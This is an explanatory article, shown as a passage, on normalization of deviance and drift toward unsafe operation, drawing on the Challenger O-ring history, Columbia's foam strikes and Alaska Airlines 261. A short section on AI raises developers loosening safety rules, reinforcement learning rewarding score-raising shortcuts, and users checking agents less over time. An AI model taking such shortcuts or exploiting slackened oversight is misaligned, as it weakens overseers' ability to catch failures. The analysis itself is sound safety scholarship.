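# Normalization of deviance and organizational drift toward the boundary of safe operation

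## The basic idea and its terms

Normalization of deviance is the process by which people come to accept a departure from what was designed or expected because it keeps happening without disaster. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term after studying the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The process is part of what safety researchers call drift, in which organizations that run hazardous systems, such as airlines, chemical plants and space agencies, approach an accident by steps that look reasonable to the people taking them.

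NASA's second shuttle accident is a simple example of the process. The shuttle's designers did not expect insulating foam to break off the external fuel tank, and the design specifications did not allow for it. Foam broke off anyway, on flight after flight, and damaged the heat-resistant tiles on the orbiter, the winged craft that carried the crew, but the orbiter kept returning safely. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how engineers concluded after the first incident that the vehicle could tolerate the damage. From then on they compared each new strike with earlier strikes instead of with the specification, and NASA eventually had a formal label, "in-family", for occurrences within past experience. In October 2002 a large piece of foam hit a ring on one of the booster rockets. Managers had classed earlier losses of foam from that part of the tank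 as in-flight anomalies, but they gave this one a lower status and let the deadline for dealing with it slip past the next two launches. On the second of those launches, foam struck Columbia's left wing. The orbiter broke up on re-entry, and all seven of the crew died.

The steps form a loop in which an event exceeds a limit, nothing bad follows, people widen the limit to include the event, and they judge the next event against the new limit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared the engineers' stock of experience to "an elastic waistband", which stretched to hold larger and larger departures from the design. To the people involved, this looks like learning, because engineers are supposed to revise their expectations when hardware comes back from flight, and they recorded a foam strike that did no serious harm as data. The Board criticized the engineers for understanding what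 was happening but never finding out why.

### The vocabulary

An *anomaly* is an observation that the system's design or theory did not predict, such as the first foam strike on the shuttle. An anomaly is not necessarily dangerous. The shuttle was really an experimental vehicle, and engineers expected many anomalies on every mission.

A *near miss* is an event that did no serious harm but could have with different luck. In the strike of October 2002, for example, a large piece of foam came loose and happened to hit a booster. People can read such an event as a sign that the system is fragile or that it is tough. NASA's analysts read the strike as a sign of toughness because it had no serious consequences, though they acknowledged that the piece was large and had done damage.

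The *safety boundary* is the limit beyond which a system can fail uncontrollably, and the *safety margin* is the distance between that limit and the way people now run the system. Usually nobody knows exactly where the boundary is. One reason, which the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen gave in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), is that a hazardous plant has several layers of protection, and a lapse in one has no visible effect while the others hold. How far one worker can safely go therefore depends on what other people, perhaps in other departments, have done to the other layers, and the margin can shrink even if that worker changes nothing.

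*Production pressure* is the influence of schedule, cost and competition on decisions that also affect safety. In the decade before the Columbia accident, the shuttle program lost over 40 percent of its budget and of its workforce, while NASA had committed to launching a space station module by February 2004. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board judged that the program "was operating too close to too many margins." Such pressure determines which problems get time and money, but seldom involves an order to be unsafe.

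Two further terms concern the people who might have stopped the drift. The *burden of proof* falls on whoever must make their case before an operation goes ahead, either those who call it safe or those who call it unsafe. *Structural secrecy* is Vaughan's term for the way division of labour and reporting lines hide how serious a problem is, without anyone concealing it. Vaughan points out in *System Effects* that everyone at NASA knew about the foam. Senior officials lacked an independent view of how much it mattered, because they relied on the judgment of the project groups that had already accepted it.

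### Normalization and drift

Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, defined "normalized" narrowly, to describe official decisions in which a working group first saw information as a signal of potential danger and then, after analysis, reinterpreted it as acceptable. "Deviance" is the sociological term for departure from a norm, which here was a technical norm for how the hardware should have performed. Normalization is thus a change in how a group classifies something, while drift is a slow movement of everyday practice toward the safety boundary through small steps that each look reasonable. An investigator would look for normalization in risk assessments and meeting records, and for drift in logbooks and schedules.

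The standard illustration of drift comes from aviation. In 2000 Alaska Airlines Flight 261, an MD-80 jet, crashed into the Pacific after a screw and nut that moved its horizontal tail failed. The threads had worn away from lack of grease. In *Why we need new accident models*, Sidney Dekker traced the greasing schedule back to the 1960s, when the manufacturer recommended lubrication every 300 to 350 flight hours. By 1985 the interval was 700 hours. It rose to 1,000 in 1987, 1,200 in 1991 and 1,600 in 1994. In 1996 a new rule set it at eight months, or about 2,550 hours. Some of these steps were by-products of other changes. The 1985 schedule called for greasing at every second general check, so when the gap between checks went from 350 to 500 hours, the greasing interval grew too.

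Dekker stresses that such extensions broke no rules and that the regulator went along with them. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, instead named the airline's insufficient lubrication as the cause of the wear, and listed the longer intervals and the regulator's approval of them as contributing factors. Investigators found no evidence on the recovered screw of adequate greasing at the last scheduled time, so it may have gone more than 5,000 hours without it. The two accounts are compatible because drift toward longer intervals had used up the safety margin for an ordinary mistake. Missing one greasing would have left the screw unattended for 600 or 700 hours under the original schedule, compared with more than 5,000 under the last one.

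Normalization and drift often occur together, as they did with the foam, where each acceptance made it easier to fly with worse damage. But one can also occur with little or none of the other. At Alaska Airlines, practice changed a great deal with rather little reinterpretation of warnings, partly because there were few warnings to reinterpret. Technicians measured the play between screw and nut, which shows how far the threads have worn, but nobody required them to keep track of the figures. A group can also accept a kind of damage without changing its practice. NASA expected launch and re-entry to harm the shuttle's tiles, and it budgeted for replacing them before the first shuttle flew. The Board calls this normalization too, though that is a loose use of the word, since there had not yet been any harmless flights to make the damage seem safe. Because NASA already treated tile damage as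 a maintenance problem, it saw the damage from foam as more of that problem.

### Rule-breaking, recklessness and bad luck

John Davies (1996), in *Risk in the rules*, reported from an interview with Vaughan that she had chosen Challenger as a typical case of people violating rules in pursuit of an organization's goal. About halfway through a year spent on the transcripts of the official hearings, she realised that the acts she had taken for violations were consistent with NASA's own rules. She eventually concluded that the disaster was a mistake produced by conformity. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, contrast her account with the "amoral calculator" model, in which decision-makers knowingly weigh what they gain by breaching a safety norm against what they may lose, and go ahead when the gain is greater.

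Sources differ on how to separate normalization of deviance from misconduct. The *Self evaluation tool*, written for the chemical industry by the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), says normalization of deviance begins when people "consciously" violate an engineering or operating limit and get away with it, which includes a good deal of what Vaughan would call misconduct. Rasmussen makes the distinction harder to draw by observing that workers practically never follow rules to the letter, which is why civil servants can strike by "working-according-to-rules". Even in nuclear plants, operators' departures from procedure tend to be rational given their workload. So after any accident, an investigator can find someone who broke a rule by following established practice.

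So a broken rule alone is weak evidence that deviance had been normalized. A better test is whether people thought, when they acted, that they were accepting a serious danger or that there was none. This is hard to apply because people who have lived through a disaster remember their earlier beliefs in light of it. Vaughan therefore worked from documents written at the time before turning to interviews.

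Normalization of deviance also differs from recklessness. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission that investigated Challenger, compared launching shuttles with known faults to Russian roulette. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board rejected the comparison because a person playing Russian roulette knows that death may be imminent. NASA's staff were working on fixes for both the foam and the earlier Challenger fault, but did not hurry because they did not think either could bring down a shuttle. That may still be negligent, but it is different from gambling with lives. Warning the staff that lives were at stake would do less to correct it, because they already knew that and had misjudged the likelihood of an accident.

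Bad luck, the remaining rival explanation, differs from drift in degree. Chance strongly affects when an accident happens and which event triggers it. In Rasmussen's view, though, if an extra precaution had removed that trigger, another would very likely have released the accident at another time. Once an organization has drifted, a normal day's variation is enough to cause an accident that would have taken a great deal of bad luck when its safety margin was wide.

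### Where the ideas come from

The British sociologist Barry Turner described the idea first, in a 1976 article on the public inquiries into three major disasters, and extended the argument in the book *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). The retrospective *Barry Turner* reproduces his sequence of stages. It starts from a notionally normal state, with accepted beliefs about hazards and matching precautions. During the *incubation period* that follows, events at odds with those beliefs accumulate unnoticed, often for years. A precipitating event exposes them, the disaster begins, and rescue and a revision of beliefs follow. Turner thought several things contribute to people missing the events during incubation. Their beliefs are rigid, insiders brush off complaints from outsiders, a conspicuous problem draws attention from a bigger one, people have stopped observing out-of-date precautions, and they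 are reluctant to fear the worst. He thought it "most unlikely" that a run of random events could by itself produce a large disaster, which needs time, resources and organization.

Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) reconstructed one such incubation period decision by decision. Rasmussen's 1997 paper gave a general model in which pressures toward lower cost and less effort push work toward the boundary of safe operation. Dekker combined these ideas under the phrase "drift into failure", and the ergonomics paper *Drifting into failure* (2014) links the phrase back to Turner by treating incubation as a period when risk rises gradually and is essentially unrecognised.

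Turner and Vaughan found incubation periods full of early warning signs that people ignored or misread. Dekker argues that in very safe systems, such as Western commercial aviation, accidents follow normal work rather than incidents. Mechanics at Alaska Airlines greased the screw at night, from a lift, working by feel through small access panels, and would have had no reason to report it because this was their normal work. If Dekker is right, a better system for reporting incidents will not catch drift. His own case supports him only in part, because there was an early warning. Within about a year of the first flights of the DC-9, the MD-80's predecessor, the manufacturer had reports of far more thread wear than it had predicted. It responded sensibly, by recommending a regular measurement of the play between screw and nut, but between 1985 and 1996 the interval between those measurements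 also lengthened, from 2,500 hours to about 9,550.

All four writers also reasoned backward from disasters. The sociologist Charles Perrow, quoted in the retrospective on Turner, objected that accident investigators study only systems that failed and leave out systems that had the same characteristics but did not fail. A long history of tolerated anomalies is weaker evidence of a cause if many organizations with such a history never have an accident.

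### The terms and questions for AI

A *frontier developer* is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. A *safety framework* is a developer's published rules on which capabilities require which tests and safeguards. Some developers call theirs a responsible scaling policy. An *AI agent* is an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools, code or other software. *Reinforcement learning* is training that adjusts a model toward behaviour that scored higher.

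Researchers have begun to ask whether frontier AI developers are drifting as NASA did, by accepting odd behaviour in their models and loosening their own rules as each release passes without catastrophe. Barkett and colleagues argue that they are, by analogy with the Challenger disaster, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They chose those cases because the records are unusually full, and they say the cases establish how such processes work, "not how often they end in failure." Determining whether AI companies are drifting in the same way requires evidence from the companies themselves.

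People who use AI agents may also check an agent's work less closely after a long run of good results. The comparison fits learning algorithms less well. Reinforcement learning might push a model toward a limit much as cost pressure pushes a workplace, if shortcuts raise the score and nothing penalizes them. The idea of drift could therefore apply to training, but normalization in Vaughan's sense requires a group that first sees a danger signal and then explains it away, and a training algorithm contains no such group.

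## How O-ring damage became an accepted flight risk

Between 1977 and January 1986, the people in charge of the space shuttle's booster rockets normalized signs of danger, in Vaughan's sense, several times. NASA reviewed every flight in writing, so the process can be traced in detail. Most of the evidence comes from the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which investigated the disaster in 1986. The two main organizations involved were Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA center in Alabama that managed the boosters, and Morton Thiokol, the company that built them in Utah.

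### The joint and its seals

Each of the shuttle's two boosters was a steel tube about twelve feet across. Thiokol shipped each booster to Florida in four segments packed with solid fuel, and workers there stacked the segments to form three "field joints". At each joint, a tongue on the bottom rim of one segment (the tang) slid into a U-shaped slot on the rim below (the clevis), and steel pins held the two together. Two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, ran around the joint to keep the burning gas inside. The primary ring, nearer the fuel, was supposed to seal the joint, and the secondary ring provided redundancy in case the primary failed.

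Neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the rings. Heat-resistant putty filled the gap on the fuel side. At ignition, the gas was meant to push the putty outward, and the compressed air ahead of it would force the primary ring into the narrow space between the metal faces. The ring had to move quickly because the rising pressure also bent the joint and widened that space, which reached its full width about 0.6 seconds after ignition. The joint between the nozzle and the booster's case also had two O-rings and putty.

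Inspectors looked for two kinds of O-ring damage when they took recovered boosters apart. *Erosion* meant that hot gas had burned away some of the rubber, though the ring could still seal. *Blow-by* meant that gas had got past a ring before it sealed, usually leaving soot behind the ring.

### From an unacceptable design to a waiver

Thiokol's analysis had predicted that pressure would close the joint more tightly. In 1977 the company tested the strength of a steel case by filling it with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. The case held, but instruments at the joint showed the tang and the inner leg of the clevis bending apart by as much as 0.052 inch at the primary O-ring. Thiokol's engineers did not think this "joint rotation" would cause significant problems, and they scheduled no further tests of it.

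Engineers at Marshall thought the joint rotation was very serious. In October 1977 Leon Ray reported that making no change to the design was "unacceptable". He then wrote two memos, which the branch chief, John Miller, signed and sent to his superior in January 1978 and January 1979. In the first, Ray warned of "hot gas leaks and resulting catastrophic failure". In the second, he objected that rotation made the primary ring work in a way that violated industry and government practice, and could leave the secondary ring out of contact with the metal it was meant to seal against. The Commission found no reply, and Thiokol apparently never received copies. Ray also took the data to two O-ring manufacturers. Staff at one thought the ring would have to perform beyond its intended design and suggested considering another type of seal.

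In 1980 a NASA committee reviewing the whole shuttle for flight asked for full-scale tests of the joint, including motor firings with the fuel at 40 to 90°F. The booster program answered that tests already done or under way were enough. That November NASA entered the joint in its Critical Items List, the register of parts whose failure could destroy the vehicle, as "Criticality 1R", where the R meant redundant. According to the entry, however, once the motor passed about 40 percent of its maximum expected pressure, nobody knew whether the secondary ring would seal if the primary failed. Arnold Aldrich, who later managed the shuttle program, told the Commission that, given that wording, he would have left off the R.

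O-rings were first damaged in flight on the shuttle's second mission, in November 1981. Inspectors found that hot gas had eroded a primary O-ring in the right booster to a depth of 0.053 inch, the deepest erosion ever found on a primary ring in a recovered field joint. The design allowed for none. Thiokol suspected holes in the putty and began testing better ways to apply it. NASA certified each launch through a series of readiness reviews, which began with the contractor and moved up through Marshall's project managers and the program office in Houston to headquarters in Washington. Nobody reported the erosion at the headquarters review for the third flight, and Marshall did not log it in its problem-tracking system.

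By the summer of 1982 new tests had persuaded Marshall's managers that Ray was right about the secondary ring. On 17 December they reclassified the joint as Criticality 1, which meant that a leak past the primary ring alone could cause the loss of the mission, the vehicle and the crew. The joint therefore violated a written NASA requirement, in force since 1977, that most shuttle systems be "fail-safe", or able to complete the mission successfully after one failure. On 28 March 1983, a week before the sixth flight, Michael Weeks signed a waiver of this requirement for the joint on behalf of NASA headquarters. Two officials told the Commission that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead. Weeks denied any connection, and remembered the boosters as "probably one of the least worrisome things we had in the program."

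The argument for the waiver was that the Air Force's Titan III rocket had flown successfully with a single O-ring in each joint, and that tests suggested the primary ring could seal the shuttle's wider gap on its own. The comparison with Titan was weaker than it looked, because Titan's insulation fitted tightly between segments and kept much of the gas away from the ring, while the shuttle relied on putty.

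Managers also kept relying on the secondary ring after NASA had formally stopped doing so. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall from November 1982, believed that the ring would fail only when every dimension of a joint was at its worst permitted value. Glynn Lunney, who helped approve the waiver, said much the same. Neither the Critical Items List nor the waiver includes that qualification, and some tracking documents still listed the joint as 1R long afterwards. Marshall's engineers and Thiokol's never agreed on how far the joint opened. They eventually planned a "referee" test to settle the question, but it was still unfinished at the time of Challenger's last flight.

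### How much erosion a ring could take

In February 1984 the tenth flight, 41-B, came back with O-ring erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint. This time Thiokol filed a problem report, and its engineers relied on a calculation that put the maximum erosion at 0.090 inch. They thought a thin jet of hot gas came through a hole in the putty and burned the ring only until the pressure on both sides of the putty evened out. In the laboratory, a ring with 0.095 inch cut out of it still sealed at 3,000 pounds per square inch, about three times the pressure in a firing motor. Marshall's problem report concluded that the erosion was "not a constraint to future launches". On 30 March 1984 headquarters approved the next flight, accepting that some erosion might occur.

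The tolerated amount of erosion had risen from zero to 0.090 inch. Mulloy later told the Commission that the safety margin was about two and a half to one, since rings had sealed with 0.125 inch missing and the worst erosion seen in a field joint was 0.053 inch. Alton Keel, who was questioning him, pointed out that in the readiness reviews Mulloy had compared a predicted maximum erosion of 0.090 inch with a demonstrated tolerance of 0.095 inch, a margin of between five and six percent. The calculation also assumed that the ring had sealed. If it had not, gas would keep flowing past it and could burn away much more.

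Several engineers were unhappy with the reasoning at the time. Keith Coates at Marshall complained that Thiokol had not shown how well a ring would seal after losing 0.065 inch, and called its plan for resolving the problem "very weak". George Morefield, chief engineer at another booster contractor, wrote to Mulloy that Titan had flown more than a thousand such joints without a failure, but that the shuttle's joint was more likely to fail. Miller warned that if the putty gave way, both rings could burn. Hans Mark, NASA's deputy administrator, ordered a formal review of the joints in April 1984. Thiokol was supposed to finish its part by the end of May, but the final answer reached headquarters in August 1985, nine flights later.

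### The leak check

One likely cause of the extra damage was a safety test. After stacking the segments, workers pressurized the space between the two O-rings to see whether they held. At low pressure, the putty alone could hold the gas back and hide a faulty primary ring, so NASA and Thiokol raised the test pressure from 50 psi to 100 and then to 200. At 200 psi, the gas would break through the putty and expose a faulty ring, but it also left holes in the putty through which hot gas could jet onto a good ring.

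Workers tested the field joints at 50 or 100 psi for the first nine flights, and inspectors found one damaged joint, although the boosters from the fourth flight sank and could not be examined. Field-joint anomalies were much more common over the next fifteen flights, when the test pressure was 200 psi. The Commission reported them on 56 percent of these flights, but its own flight-by-flight list shows them on only six of the fifteen, or 40 percent. The higher figure may come from counting damaged joints instead of flights.

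The putty had changed as well as the test pressure. The original had gone out of production, and Thiokol had switched to another brand on the eighth flight, shortly before the tests at 200 psi began. The nozzle joints help to separate the two explanations because their test pressure rose on a different schedule. The share of flights with nozzle-ring damage rose from 12 percent at 50 psi to 56 percent at 100 psi and 88 percent at 200 psi, and the last increase came well after the change of putty. Eight flights at each pressure are too few to be conclusive, but the pattern fits the explanation based on pressure.

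Brian Russell of Thiokol had suggested as early as April 1984 that the higher leak-test pressure might be increasing the erosion. Thiokol and NASA kept the higher pressure because they wanted to be sure that the test was checking the ring. That choice was defensible, and the holes the test blew in the putty did help gas reach the ring promptly and push it into place. But the choice also made ring damage a normal result of following the safety procedure.

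### Cold weather and a ring that never sealed

On 24 January 1985, flight 51-C lifted off with its O-rings at 53°F, the coldest launch up to then. Four joints showed damage. In two field joints, gas had blown past the primary ring, and in one of them it had heated the secondary ring for the first time. Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist at Thiokol, found the grease between the rings blackened "just like coal" along a wide arc.

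Thiokol told Marshall in February that low temperature had made blow-by more likely and that the next flight could show the same behavior. It concluded that "the condition is not desirable but is acceptable." Mulloy included the temperature finding in an 18-page briefing for the shuttle projects office at Marshall. For the headquarters review on 21 February, the briefing was cut to one page, which omitted temperature and listed the risk as acceptable on the grounds that the exposure was brief and the joint was redundant. NASA had officially declared the joint non-redundant more than two years earlier.

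Thiokol then measured how fast a squeezed O-ring springs back when the metal moves away from it. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. The gap in a real joint opened in well under a second, so a cold ring could not follow it by springiness alone. Gas pressure also pushed the ring into place in a real joint, however, so the test did not show that a ring at 50°F must fail.

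A warm flight produced an even worse result. In June 1985 Thiokol dismantled a nozzle joint from flight 51-B, which had launched in April at 75°F. The primary ring had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inch to erosion, nearly twice the supposed maximum of 0.090 inch. The secondary ring had held but had lost 0.032 inch. Mulloy explained that the limit still applied, but only to a ring that sealed. He said this one had been faulty from the start, and the putty had hidden the fault because workers had tested the joint at only 100 psi. The remedy was to test nozzle joints at 200 psi as well. At the next headquarters review, on 2 July, nobody mentioned that the erosion was far beyond the predicted maximum, which Thiokol had by then lowered to 0.070 inch.

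Marshall did respond in July by placing a *launch constraint* on the nozzle joint. Under a 1980 Marshall rule, a constraint stayed in force until engineers had fixed the problem or had enough reason to conclude that it would not occur on the coming flight. Mulloy took the constraint to mean that he had to discuss the problem before each launch and check that recent damage was "within our experience base". He waived it for six flights in a row and then for Challenger. These waivers are hard to justify under the written definition, since everyone expected more erosion, though Vaughan came to see such waivers as NASA following its own procedures. Neither the program office in Houston nor headquarters seems to have known about the constraint.

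The constraint did not cover the field joints, whose secondary ring was less dependable. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, told Mulloy that if the erosion analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, it should at least have been suspect for the field joint. Mulloy answered that workers were already testing the field joints at 200 psi. Boisjoly had already raised the same concern on 31 July 1985, when he wrote to Thiokol's vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, that if what happened in the nozzle joint happened in a field joint, it would be "a jump ball" whether the joint held. He thought a crew could be lost.

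On 19 August Thiokol and Marshall finally briefed headquarters on all the O-ring damage so far. They called the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint "most critical" and urged faster work on a fix. They also said it was safe to keep flying as long as every joint passed the 200-psi leak check. The Commission judged the briefing detailed enough to require corrective action before the next flight.

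Thiokol set up a task force the next day and soon had 43 ideas for redesigning the field joint, but the work went slowly. Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager who sat in on the task force, began a report in October with the word "HELP!" He had come to think that the company should ship no more motors until it had fixed the joint. When the Commission asked whether he had voiced this, he replied, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

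In December Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although the redesign was far from finished. Russell, who drafted the request, said he did so "because I was asked to do it." As he understood it, Marshall's director of engineering wanted old problems off the list. On 23 January 1986 somebody at Marshall marked the problem closed. Mulloy called this an error and said it was why the constraint was missing from Challenger's readiness review. The dates fit his explanation poorly, because headquarters held its review on 15 January, eight days before the closure, although Marshall had already recorded Thiokol's request in December.

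### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

Challenger's next mission, 51-L, was the shuttle program's twenty-fifth. Crosswinds prevented a launch on 27 January, and the forecast for launch time the next morning was about 26°F. When Ebeling heard the forecast, he called Thiokol's seal engineers together. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site in Florida, arranged for them to talk to NASA by telephone. The main call began at about 8:45 p.m. and involved 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida, who worked from charts Thiokol had faxed.

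Boisjoly argued that in the cold, the primary ring might fail too late for the secondary to help. If the primary failed in the first 0.17 seconds after ignition, the secondary would very probably seal. Between 0.17 and 0.33 seconds it was less likely to seal, and after that it was unlikely to, because the joint had opened too far. Cold would harden the rubber and thicken the grease, so the primary would take longer to seat. Boisjoly compared pushing a cold ring into the gap to shoving a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. His evidence was the springiness tests and the heavy soot from the 53°F flight.

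The evidence on temperature was patchy. Someone on the call pointed out that flight 61-A, in October 1985, had also had blow-by, at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the 53°F flight had been much worse, but he could not quantify the effect of temperature. Thiokol's own charts listed four ground firings at 47 to 52°F with no blow-by, though workers had packed the putty more carefully for those tests than they could for a flight. Mulloy cited two laboratory tests in which a ring had sealed at 30°F, but in a test device, not a real joint. The table shows part of the flight record from the Commission's list. Nobody that night plotted the undamaged flights beside the damaged ones, which would have made the case against a cold launch much stronger.

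| Flight | Date | Joint temperature | O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-2 | November 1981 | 70°F | 0.053-inch erosion in a field joint |
| 41-B | February 1984 | 57°F | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint |
| 51-A | November 1984 | 67°F | None |
| 51-C | January 1985 | 53°F | Erosion and blow-by in two field joints; one secondary ring heated |
| 51-B | April 1985 | 75°F | 0.171-inch erosion in a nozzle joint; primary ring never sealed |
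| 51-J | October 1985 | 79°F | None |
| 61-A | October 1985 | 75°F | Blow-by in two field joints; nozzle-joint erosion |
| 61-C | January 1986 | 58°F | Erosion in a field joint; nozzle-joint erosion and blow-by |
| 51-L (Challenger) | January 1986 | About 28°F at the coldest point | Field joint failed |

Lund gave Thiokol's recommendation not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F, the coldest temperature at which the shuttle had flown. Mulloy then asked for the view of Joe Kilminster, the Thiokol vice president in charge of the boosters, who said he could not recommend a launch against the engineers' advice. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch over the contractor's objection. In his own later account, Hardy said he had been appalled by Thiokol's reading of some of the data rather than by the recommendation.

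Mulloy argued that nothing in the charts changed the basis on which the shuttle had been flying since 1982. He also objected to a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one, and at some point asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. The question behind this now notorious remark was reasonable, because a 53°F limit would have stopped NASA from launching through much of the winter, and the only argument for that exact number was that nobody had flown colder.

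At about 10:30 Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, and the Thiokol group talked among themselves for half an hour. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, said they needed to make a management decision. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, kept objecting. Thompson sketched the joint on a pad in front of the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Both stopped when they saw they were not persuading the managers. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth manager, Calvin Wiggins, made the decision, and by Boisjoly's account no engineer in the room spoke in favor of launching.

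When the call resumed at about 11:00, Kilminster read out the new position, which was that the cold was a concern but the data were inconclusive. He said a ring could lose three times as much rubber as in the previous worst case and still seal, and that if the primary failed, the secondary was in position to take over. The factor of three was correct for the 0.038 inch lost on the cold flight a year earlier, but for the 0.053 inch lost on the second flight it was less than two and a half. Kilminster's position also relied once more on the secondary ring, which NASA had stopped listing as a backup in 1982. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke up.

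McDonald had argued with Mulloy and Reinartz in Florida during the break, and he continued after the call. He said he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had let the shuttle fly outside the conditions its motors were qualified for. Reinartz had understood those conditions to be 40 to 90°F. Mulloy argued that the 40°F limit applied to the average temperature of the fuel, which was still about 55°F. McDonald called this asinine, because that much fuel would barely cool even after hours of extreme cold, regardless of what happened to the O-rings.

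### Who had to prove what

Before a shuttle flight, the contractor normally had to show that its hardware was ready. Boisjoly and Lund both testified to the Commission that the burden of proof was reversed that night. "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," Lund said. The engineers could not do so because, as Feynman pointed out to Boisjoly, some of the seals had survived earlier flights, and any proof that they must fail would have been wrong. Thiokol could not have used the same evidence to prove that the joint was safe at 26°F either, so whichever side had to prove its case was likely to lose.

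NASA's managers remembered the evening differently. Hardy thought the discussion was much like those before earlier flights, and Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider. Mason said Marshall's remarks had made little difference to his thinking. The Commission instead concluded that Thiokol's management had changed its position at Marshall's urging, against the views of its engineers, to accommodate a major customer. Lund's testimony is good evidence for the shift in the burden of proof, since he had nothing to gain from admitting that he had failed to notice it.

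The dispute went no higher that night. At about 11:30 Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich about rough seas in the booster recovery area but did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy testified that he considered the seals an issue for his own level, and that Thiokol and Marshall had resolved it. At about 5:00 in the morning he told Marshall's director, William Lucas, that Thiokol had raised a concern about the cold but then recommended a launch. Aldrich, the launch director and the head of shuttle flights at headquarters all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objection.

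A few hours later, NASA seems to have shifted the burden of proof again, this time over ice that had built up on the launch tower overnight. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, told NASA it could not assure a safe flight because nobody had launched in such conditions. Its representatives never said "no-go", and NASA's engineers calculated that falling ice would miss the vehicle. The Commission found Rockwell's advice ambiguous, but thought NASA had again appeared to want proof of danger instead of proof of safety. The ice played no part in the accident.

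Challenger lifted off at 11:38, when the air was 36°F. The coldest part of the lowest field joint on the right booster was about 28°F. Smoke came from that joint within a second of ignition, a flame appeared there at 58 seconds, and the vehicle broke apart at 73 seconds, killing all seven crew members. The Commission's investigators later tested O-rings in a small rig with the metal faces as close together as they had probably been in that joint. The rings did not seal consistently without blow-by until the temperature reached 55°F.

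## Why engineers and managers agreed to keep flying

The Presidential Commission, often called the Rogers Commission, put most of the blame for the Challenger launch on managers. NASA had planned more flights than it had the resources for, and managers at Marshall overrode the engineers who warned them about the cold. The Commission also found that managers had broken rules about reporting problems to their superiors and had accepted more and more O-ring damage, apparently "because they got away with it the last time." The press turned this into a story about officials who knew the danger and launched anyway to stay on schedule.

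Vaughan started from the same story and came to reject most of it. She agrees that NASA was under heavy pressure to launch, but in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* she argues that the pressure affected engineers as well as managers, by shaping what seemed reasonable to them before anyone weighed a particular risk. In her account, the people who worked on the boosters sincerely thought them safe enough to fly, and they reached that belief together while following NASA's procedures.

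### Vaughan's evidence

In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) describes how she reached this view. She worked from over 122,000 pages of NASA documents at the National Archives, transcripts of the public hearings, and about 9,000 pages of transcripts from 160 interviews that government investigators had conducted for the Commission. Nearly 60 percent of those interviewees never testified to the Commission. She used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the engineers' risk assessments for every shuttle launch, and she interviewed many of the participants herself. She waited until 1992 to interview the five key NASA managers, when she knew enough to ask them questions the Commission had not asked. Her first interviews with them lasted four to eight hours each.

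Vaughan was surprised to find that the Thiokol engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had themselves prepared the risk assessment charts for earlier missions, in which they recommended flying despite O-ring damage. According to her, Boisjoly and Ray both considered the boosters an acceptable risk until the pre-launch teleconference.

She thinks the Commission missed this because it had only three months. Its members depended on briefings from their investigators, and they searched the documents by name and keyword, which separated what they found from its context. Fifteen working engineers had taken part in the teleconference, but the Commission called only the seven who had opposed the launch. It also looked at the engineering charts for the boosters but not for other parts of the shuttle. Feynman was astonished to find the words "acceptable risk" on the booster charts. Vaughan found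 the same words on the charts for other components, because a 1981 NASA procedure required engineers to decide before every flight whether the dangers they could not remove were acceptable.

Some of her corrections are less damaging to the Commission than she suggests. She is right that it misquoted Ray's 1977 memo, which called making "no change" to the joint unacceptable and then listed ways to improve it. But by early 1979 Ray and his branch chief, Miller, were calling Thiokol's design "completely unacceptable", according to *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in a history of the Marshall center. So the engineers and managers did not agree at first, but came to agree over several years, largely because every test firing of a full motor succeeded. Alex McCool, who directed the Marshall laboratory responsible for the joint, said afterwards that "no one really took it with seriousness",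 including himself.

The Marshall history also argues that the Commission oversimplified. But it relies heavily on the testimony of Marshall's own engineers and managers, so it is not a neutral check on Vaughan's account.

### Five steps from a warning to a launch

In her 1996 book, Vaughan broke the history of the O-rings into a sequence of five steps, which the booster group repeated from one launch to the next:

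1. signals of potential danger
2. an official act acknowledging escalated risk
3. a review of the evidence
4. an official act accepting the risk, which normalizes the deviance
5. the launch

The erosion on flight 41-B in February 1984 set off one such round. Thiokol officially acknowledged the erosion in a problem report and reviewed it by comparing predicted erosion with laboratory results. Marshall then accepted it by deciding not to hold up later launches.

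The fourth step gave the group a standard, and a safe flight turned that standard into a precedent for judging the next anomaly. Vaughan calls this the *production of culture*, where culture means the solutions that people work out for shared problems and then pass on as rules and habits. One manager told her that after the first anomaly, "You can't go back." In her view, the first acceptance mattered most because the design had allowed for no damage.

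The group could repeat the sequence for years because the evidence of danger rarely looked alarming when it arrived. Everyone expected a new and reusable vehicle to come back with something to repair. Vaughan divides the warnings that engineers saw into three kinds:

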